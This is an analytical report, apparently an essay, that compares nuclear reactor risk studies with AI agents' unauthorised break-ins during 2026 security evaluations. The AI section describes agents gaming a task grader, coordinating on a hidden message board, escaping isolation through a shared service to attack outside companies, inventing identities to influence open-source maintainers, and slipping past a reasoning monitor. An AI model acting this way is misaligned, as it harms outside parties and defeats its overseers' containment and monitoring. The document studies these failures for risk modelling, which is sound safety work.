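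Even with such records, the beta-factor model would fit a chain of attack steps poorly. Take the five steps against weak and strong targets, where each step succeeds half the time and the first two both succeed 41% of the time. Fitted to those two numbers, in its exact form because the probabilities are not small, the model predicts that all five steps succeed 39% of the time. The true figure is 29.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 3%. The model's estimate is much closer than the one that assumes independence, but it is too high because the model assumes that whatever makes two steps succeed makes all five succeed. Even against a weak target, each step still fails one time in ten.

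Nuclear regulators got their data by agreeing to share it through an OECD project, which several countries started in 1994. Members still need about two years to write the rules for recording a new type of component and begin exchanging data. A country can see the records for a component and period only if it contributes its own complete records for them, and a legal agreement keeps the data confidential. AI companies could do the same for failures of their safeguards, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure and be willing to report near misses.

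Without such data, a modeller can at least try several values of β and see how much the result changes. The IAEA recommends trying zero and the worst case of about 0.2. That upper limit comes from experience with pumps, valves and generators, so it does not tell us the limit for AI safeguards. Two filters with the same blind spot could have a β close to one. A modeller who has not tested two safeguards together should therefore try values up to one.

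## Nuclear risk estimates compared with later accidents

Nuclear engineers have had half a century to compare a step-by-step risk estimate with real accidents, longer than anyone in another field. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted such an estimate because its figures for the possible damage were alarming. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

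In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a major reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), reports that the Atomic Energy Commission didn't believe the numbers and attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

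### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. More than 50 people worked on it for over three years. The NRC, which had taken over as regulator, published the final report in October 1975 as WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study.

The team modelled two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its event trees started from disturbances such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and it used fault trees for the safety systems to estimate the probabilities at the branches. The team then added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core. It used further models to estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm.

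The study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for each reactor, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or between one in 100,000 years and one in 4,000. At the central estimate, the 100 reactors to which the study applied its results would have about one melt every 200 years. The executive summary compared nuclear accidents with plane crashes and hurricanes. According to a later NRC history, the summary's assurance "belied" the uncertainty of the calculations.

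### What the Lewis review found

After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and that a factor of five was too small.

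Their clearest example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, all fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The team calculated 10⁻¹² on the assumption that rods fail independently, and 10⁻⁶ on the assumption that one failure in a hundred affects all three, which amounts to a beta factor of 0.01. It then took the geometric mean of the two:

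√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the study's answer, and is the right estimate for someone who gives each assumption an even chance of being true. Even someone who gives the common-cause assumption only a 1% chance should arrive at about 10⁻⁸, ten times the study's answer. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The single-rod failure rate came from experiments and may well have been accurate, but it had almost no bearing on which of these answers was right.

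Other mistakes understated risk in some cases and overstated it in others. The team extended its results from two reactors to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between them. For example, Peach Bottom had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many similar reactors lacked it. The team also overstated risk by leaving out people's ability to improvise in an emergency, as the staff had done during the Browns Ferry fire.

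Science Applications, Inc.'s later *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's mean figure was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow.

The reviewers accepted that no tree can list every accident, and asked whether the missing sequences could at least double the total risk. Some thought that unidentified sequences would raise the total by a small multiple at most, because nobody had found an important new one since 1975. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show the total was well below the limit set by experience. The reviewers also rejected the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

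They advised the industry to concentrate on the common causes, most of which it could list, because nobody could prove that the trees covered every way such a cause might act. They named eight causes, including fires, earthquakes, massive electrical failure, and "floods, tsunamis".

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. According to Bartel, the NRC said that the summary understated the uncertainties and the full consequences of accidents, that the peer review had been inadequate, and that nobody should use the absolute risk figures uncritically. It did not reject fault trees or the study's findings about which accidents mattered most. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with the presenter that this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

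### Did the study foresee Three Mile Island?

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that carried heat away from the reactor had stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which stuck open while the control panel indicated it had closed. The reactor lost its cooling water through the valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency pumps that would have replaced the lost water.

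Engineers call this a small loss-of-coolant accident. Before 1975 they worried mainly about large ones, in which a main pipe breaks and the reactor empties quickly. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, equipment disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this finding. The study also predicted that the containment building would hold in an accident of this type, and it largely did.

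The study deserves credit for this, because its ranking contradicted what most engineers believed. But "disturbances, small leaks and human error" is broad enough to fit many possible accidents. Bartel notes that the model of Surry contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. Surry's reactor also came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators.

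The omission matters because the operators' mistake was a common cause. The emergency pumps worked and the operators could have left them running, but one false belief about the amount of water in the reactor defeated both protections. When Lewis and colleagues listed the limitations of the study's treatment of people, they had included the possibility that operators might make an accident much worse.

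The accident is weaker evidence about the frequency of core melts. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 2%. At the upper end of the study's range, it was about 10%. This suggests that the central estimate was too low for the plants of the 1970s, but a rate can't be estimated with much confidence from one event.

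### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed and powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose defences were designed for a wave of about six metres. It flooded diesel generators, electrical switchgear and batteries, many of them in basements, and wrecked the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days.

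One air-cooled generator in a separate building survived. Operators used it to power two other reactors and bring them safely to a cold shutdown. The generator needed no seawater and stood away from the flooded basements, so it lacked the weaknesses that the other generators shared.

The Reactor Safety Study had also identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important route to a core melt, and the NRC adopted a rule on it in 1988. But the probability of a melt by this route depends on why the power fails. Suppose a plant loses the grid once in ten years, each of its two diesel generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and a tenth of those failures affect both. The plant then loses all power about once in 4,300 years. If staff restore power in time in nine cases out of ten, a melt follows about once in 43,000 years. If a wave also floods both generators once in 1,000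 years, and staff can't restore power afterward, the wave alone raises the risk of a melt more than fortyfold.

Monthly starting tests could show how often the generators share an ordinary fault, but only a study of the coastline would reveal the wave.

Early risk analyses mostly left out flooding from outside the plant. Bartel explains that WASH-1400 covered only events inside a plant at full power, including leaks and internal floods. The NRC analysed earthquakes and flooding in a 1990 study of five American plants, he says. Those results could not provide a tsunami frequency for the Japanese coast.

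Tsunamis were on Lewis and colleagues' list in 1978, and in 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, made a trial calculation that gave a wave height of more than 15 metres. The company asked for further study instead of building higher defences. A scenario can be missing from the risk figure even when analysts know about it, if they leave its frequency at zero while they wait for better evidence.

Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, viewed the 1975 study more favourably in a talk four decades later. Bartel quotes him as saying that it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were more or less right. The claim about sequences is defensible if a sequence means something as broad as "small leak" or "loss of all power", but not if it includes the reason several protections failed together, which an analyst needs to know to get the probability right.

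### Predicted and observed core melts

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 figure applied to all of them, there should have been about one core melt. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima are the three accidents usually listed, though whether three is too many depends on what one counts.

Each interval in the table is the range of rates that fits the count with 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many events if the true rate is one in 20,000.

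| What one counts | Events | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval | Chance under the 1975 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 | 26% |
| The same plus Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Each melted reactor separately | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 0.4% |
| Three accidents plus three early partial melts | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 1,500 | 0.06% |

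Chernobyl could be left out on the grounds that the study modelled American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl had a Soviet graphite design with different physics and no comparable containment. Excluding that design removes one accident but only a few hundred reactor-years. The argument for including Chernobyl is that analysts could use the same reasoning to dismiss any accident afterwards, since every reactor differs from Surry in some way.

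The last row adds accidents at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Some fuel melted in each, though much less than at Three Mile Island. Fermi 1 was an experimental breeder reactor, and the French reactors were gas-cooled. These accidents belong in a count of how often power reactors of any type damage their fuel, but they are a poor test of a model of large water-cooled plants.

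The study gave a rate per reactor, so the three Fukushima meltdowns count as three events. But the calculation behind the interval and the 0.4% assumes that meltdowns happen independently, and one tsunami caused all three. The five meltdowns therefore provide about as much information as three accidents. Treating them as five independent events when testing the model would repeat the mistake the Lewis reviewers found in the model.

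For the three accidents, the interval only just includes one in 20,000, and the best estimate is three times higher. The record also fits the upper end of the study's range, one in 4,000. It fits badly with the claim that the mean was 12 times too high. If that claim were true, the expected number of core melts by now would be only about 0.1, so even two accidents would be very surprising.

American reactors alone provide less evidence, with one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. That count is compatible with any rate from about one in 200,000 to one in 900 per reactor-year. The NRC's 1990 study, which had 15 more years of data, found that plants were safer than the 1975 study had estimated. That may be true, because operators changed their training and equipment after Three Mile Island. But the roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a melt since then show only that the rate is probably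 below one in 1,500. Showing in the same way that it is below one in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 140 years with today's number of reactors worldwide.

### Using events that stopped short of an accident

Analysts need not wait for a major accident if they can learn from events that went only part of the way to one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, someone closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that any precursors of major accidents missing from the study had so far "escaped recognition", with the possible exception of Browns Ferry.

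The NRC now looks for such events systematically in its accident sequence precursor programme. Analysts read the reports that plants must file and select those in which an accident chain began or a safety system was out of action. They place each event on the plant's event tree and set the failure probability of everything that failed to one. Equipment that worked or wasn't needed keeps its usual failure probability. They then use the model to calculate the conditional probability that the event would have ended in core damage.

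The first results came out in 1982. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 were significant. Three Mile Island ranked first, with a probability of 100%, and the Browns Ferry fire ranked second.

A case in the Lewis review shows how the arithmetic works. During a test at an American-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany, staff found that the system for inserting the control rods did not work. No accident followed because nothing had happened that required a rapid shutdown. Plants tested the system monthly, so such a fault would last about two weeks on average before anyone found it. A reactor has about six significant disturbances a year that require the rods, or 0.23 in two weeks. The chance of at least one during the fault is therefore

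1 − e^(−0.23) = 0.21

The analyst must then multiply this by the chance that the core melts if a disturbance occurs and the rods fail. If the model's figure for that chance is one in ten, the conditional probability of a melt is about 2%. If the figure is one in a hundred, the probability is 0.2%. She can't tell from the test in Germany which figure is right, because the operators never had to cope with the next step.

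The same event bears on the earlier step more directly. The NRC's staff counted one such failure in 659 reactor-years. Since each fault lasts about a twenty-sixth of a year, the chance that the system is out of action when a reactor needs it is

(1/659) × (1/26) ≈ 0.00006

This rate is four to five times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. It was calculated from the operating record of the whole system, so it includes failures from common causes, which the study team had tried to estimate from single rods. But one event is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than 200, and the study's figure is within that range.

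### When the rest of the chain is a guess

The Browns Ferry fire shows how much the unobserved steps can matter. An appendix to WASH-1400 estimated that, given the fire, the chance of a core melt was one in 300. The estimate depended partly on four relief valves, which failed after five and a half hours. An earlier failure would have been more dangerous because the reactor was hotter then. The appendix assumed that such valves fail at random at a constant rate, with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance that they would have failed earlier.

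Lewis and colleagues explain that the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and that the operators had used up the air by opening and closing them. The time of failure therefore depended on how often they did so. The team's reasoning would give a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next. Lewis and colleagues therefore declined to judge whether one in 300 was better than other people's figures. They also warned against treating every close call as a near miss. Cars on a two-way street pass within a few feet of each other all day, and the distance alone doesn't show how often one crosses the line. The same caution would apply to treating an AI incident as a precursor.

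Adding up the scores creates another problem. Suppose a disturbance happens once every ten reactor-years, and each of two independent safeguards then fails one time in a hundred. In 100,000 reactor-years there will be, on average, 10,000 disturbances and one accident.

| How far the event went | Number of events | Chance of an accident, as scored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard worked | 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
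| First failed, second worked | 99 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| Both failed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The scores add up to about three accidents, although every probability in the table is correct. Each row is already a fair estimate of the accident rate, so adding them counts the same risk three times. To estimate the rate, an analyst should choose one stage, count the events that reached it, and multiply by the probability of the remaining steps.

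Precursors used this way can test part of a model against real operation. If the model predicts 100 events in which the first safeguard fails and the records contain 300, the model is wrong about the early steps. If the counts match, that supports the model's estimate for those steps together, including any dependence between them. This is stronger evidence than separate tests of each component, but the estimate for the last step still comes from the model.

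Lewis and colleagues argued that independent safeguards give many chances to learn from experience. If three such safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands, a plant operator would see about 100 cases in which the first two failed for every case in which all three did. A common cause can remove most of those warnings by disabling several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

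## AI agents' break-ins of 2026 and what risk models had assumed

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of real companies. Nobody had told them to attack those companies, and the known damage was limited. The incidents therefore resemble the precursors that nuclear analysts collect, in which a chain of events goes part of the way to something worse. Analysts can also use them to check risk models' assumptions about independence and about which scenarios to include.

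The largest incident took place in July, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and prove that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

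### Agents that followed one another

A simple model of such a test treats the agents as independent, each with the same small chance of attacking an outside company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 700 that attacked were 3.5% of the total. Under this model, that rate implies a 97% chance of at least one attack in a later test with 100 agents.

If those 100 agents couldn't communicate, the prediction would probably be far too high, because most of the attackers in July joined after others had started. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

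A modeller who relied on a rate measured on isolated agents would have erred in the other direction. Suppose a tester had run agents one at a time and found that one in 10,000 attacks an outsider. Among 20,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers is two, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If the first attacker brings in 480 others (90% of 533), the expected number of attackers rises to over 400. The tester would have been right about single agents and about the chance that an attack starts, but would have underestimated the expected number of attackers by a factor of about 200.

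Sharing results also makes an attack more likely to succeed. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and later a way to make the company's servers reveal data. Another agent was the first to run commands there. Suppose an attack has three steps and a single agent has a 5% chance of working out each one. If 100 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes all three is

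1 − (1 − 0.05³)¹⁰⁰ = 0.012

If they share everything, the whole group passes a step as soon as one agent does, and the chance becomes

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)³ = 0.98

Modellers can get the 5% from tests of single agents, but those tests don't show which formula to use. Misuse models that start from one AI system's benchmark score have the same problem, because OpenAI expects criminals to copy the tactic.

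The second formula overstates the benefit of sharing because it treats 100 agents as 100 independent attempts. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and copies of one model probably get stuck in the same places. Hundreds of agents worked for days on their real aim, which was to trick the program that graded their tasks, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to do it.

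### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and agents received messages from other agents. If these three conditions were independent and each occurred in one test in ten, all three would occur together in one test in a thousand.

OpenAI's findings suggest that the conditions were closely linked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and during training the model had sometimes earned rewards by probing its surroundings for tools it wasn't supposed to use. A persistent agent with an impossible task therefore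 tended to search its surroundings, which led it to the board, so the third condition was much more likely once the first two were present.

Two of OpenAI's barriers also had a common cause of failure. One was supposed to keep agents apart and the other to keep them off the internet, but both depended on the same internal service, which supplied agents with software packages. Agents used the service to leave one another messages and exploited a flaw in it to get online. Both sets of safety equipment at Browns Ferry had a similar shared weakness, because their cables ran through the same room. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

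The agents also shared a false assumption, which came from reading the ExploitGym paper, that a grader would check how they got each flag. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But because they expected the check, they looked for ways to fool the grader, and this search led them to Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. One mistaken belief led to a long series of harmful actions, as it did with the operators at Three Mile Island.

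This matters for step checks too, because modellers use benchmarks like ExploitGym to estimate attack steps. Its developers think 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, yet only 22% had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Either the developers' estimate is too high or models had solved some tasks in ways that shouldn't count. If the scores are inflated, a modeller who bases several steps on them will overestimate all of those steps together.

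### One contractor, three companies

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. All three happened in exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

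In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during an exercise that Irregular had also built.

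Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures after Anthropic's to a single exercise, in which a made-up company's name happened to match a real web domain. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes OpenAI describing the same coincidence.

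Irregular's account seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents came from three different exercises. Both accounts can be true if Irregular means only the incident with the matching name, which is the one it mainly discusses. That exercise was a single common cause that affected several companies. Anthropic's other incidents involved the same contractor and the same kind of mistake, an open connection, but no matching name. The companies' statements don't show whether one faulty setting opened the connection in every exercise or people made the same mistake several times.

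Other break-ins in 2026 had different causes. OpenAI explains that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to make conditions closer to those of a real attack. EDRM (2026), a legal-technology organisation, reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. It failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

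| Test | Who ran it | How agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, with OpenAI models | OpenAI | They exploited a flaw in a shared service |
| Hacking exercises, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models | Irregular | The connection was open by mistake |
| Simulated network, with Anthropic and OpenAI models | AISI | AISI had opened the connection on purpose |

An analyst estimating how often containment fails should therefore not count the three companies' breaches at Irregular as three independent failures, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of a breach during outside tests. If the breaches are independent, at least one company has a breach in 14% of years, and all three do in one year out of 8,000. If all three breaches would come from the same fault at a shared contractor, both chances are 5%, which makes a year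 with any breach less likely but a year with all three 400 times more likely.

Even when the tests' network faults differed, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks, to measure what the AI models could do without them. A risk model that multiplied the chance of a containment failure by the classifiers' usual failure rate would have counted a defence that was switched off.

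Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have stopped its first three incidents. The classifiers on one of its newer models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that reasoning. A safety case that multiplies a model's chance of misbehaving by the monitor's average miss rate would be too optimistic here, because the reasoning that led the model to do harm also made the monitor more likely to miss it.

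### An attacker missing from the list

None of these incidents fits the nine cyber-attack models that SaferAI published in December 2025. Each model starts with a human attacker who picks a kind of target and uses AI as a tool. In the 2026 incidents, an agent under test attacked a bystander, and no person had chosen the victim.

Murray and colleagues set out to model misuse and did not claim to cover every risk, so the incidents don't count as a failed prediction. They do show that modelling more combinations may not cover the risks more completely. The team considered about 560 combinations, but even if it had modelled them all, it would not have covered these incidents, because the attacker in every combination is a person or a group of people.

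The team had also argued that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. The incidents fell within that period, but the argument may still be right, because the known damage is probably tiny compared with a year's losses from ordinary cyber crime. A leak term above zero could in principle have allowed for attacks like these, but there was little data on past attacks from which to estimate one. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

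At least one developer had listed a broader category of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a threat model for sabotage by AI systems acting autonomously. In it, Anthropic argued, partly from pre-release tests, that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals that conflicted with their developers'. The break-ins are compatible with that claim, because Anthropic found no sign in any of its four incidents that a model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task.

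Anthropic also acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits. As with "small leak" in the Reactor Safety Study, a list of risks can include a broad category but omit the particular route to harm. One of Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems a month before the company published the February report, but the company didn't find out until August.

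Assessors would have been more likely to find this scenario if they had started from the AI system and what its surroundings allow it to do, as Wisakanto and colleagues propose, instead of from the attacker. A careful assessment of an agent in a hacking test would have included the shared software service and any open connection.

### Rates without a denominator

Risk modellers who try to turn these incidents into a probability will get very different answers depending on which published numbers they use. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. Seven runs out of that total is about one in 69 million.

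A model of containment needs the conditional probability that an agent attacks outsiders once it can reach them, and none of these figures is that probability. Calculating it requires the number of runs that had an open connection and ended without incident, which the companies don't give. Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the models correctly described the exercise as a simulation.

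The evidence on the July attack has the same gap. Wijk and colleagues could report only that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and OpenAI removed some quantitative details from their report to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also chose most of the transcripts it gave them by searching for signs that an agent had used the message board. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents already on the board and is little evidence about agents that never found it.

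Disclosure depends on who looks for break-ins and what they decide to publish. Anthropic started searching only after OpenAI's announcement, and the two affected organisations it initially reached had not noticed the break-ins. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

OpenAI invited outside investigators, but Wijk and colleagues report that it limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. The investigators acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

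Some of the evidence may be unreliable because a model involved in the attack helped review it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that an agent had disguised, though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

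Public databases can also introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers the breaches at Irregular by all three companies' models, and a second entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the breaches by Anthropic's models again. An analyst who counted entries would count Anthropic's breaches twice.

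### Causes that change on a second look

Companies also decide what caused their own incidents, and their first explanation can be wrong. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. An analyst relying on that account would have recorded an open internet connection as the cause and concluded that closing it would solve the problem.

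In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. That changes the risk model, because closing the connection at one contractor would not remove a tendency that the model has in every other test.

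The reassessment also weakened Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that newer models might behave better, which it had made because the research model stopped by itself. When researchers re-ran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on with the attack. An analyst who had counted on the model stopping as a reliable safeguard would have been relying on a single atypical run.

### Records that would make these precursors

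Analysts could use such incidents as nuclear regulators use precursors if developers also recorded the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a register covers 100,000 tests that were meant to be sealed. The connection was open by mistake in 2,000 of them, the agent contacted a real outside system in 50 of those, and it broke in ten times. The chance of a break-in is then

2,000/100,000 × 50/2,000 × 10/50 = 1/10,000

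An analyst could use the same counts for a test with deliberate internet access, such as AISI's, by setting the first factor to one. The chance then rises to one in 200, if agents behave the same way when they know they are online. The register would also have to record the model, contractor, exercise and active safeguards for each run. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first search came from one exercise and hit the same company, so they are weak evidence about other exercises.

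METR has published its own list of what an investigation should establish. According to The Decoder, the list includes which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Those answers would help an analyst classify the cause of an incident, but the analyst would still need to know how many agent runs passed without incident.

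OpenAI could already have made entries in such a register before July. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent with a blocked task tried to reach the internet through the software service, and that by 26 May agents had succeeded. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they decided it didn't have to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service, and OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and replaced the service. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents were leaving messages for one another again.

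A precursor analyst looking at the events of May would have assigned a probability of one to both barriers failing, then asked what barriers remained between the agents and an outside company. She could not have assumed that the repairs had restored the first two, because the message board quickly returned. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the board's significance.

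METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident periods, and that employees may share confidential information with METR. Those transcripts could supply some of the uneventful runs missing from the published reports.
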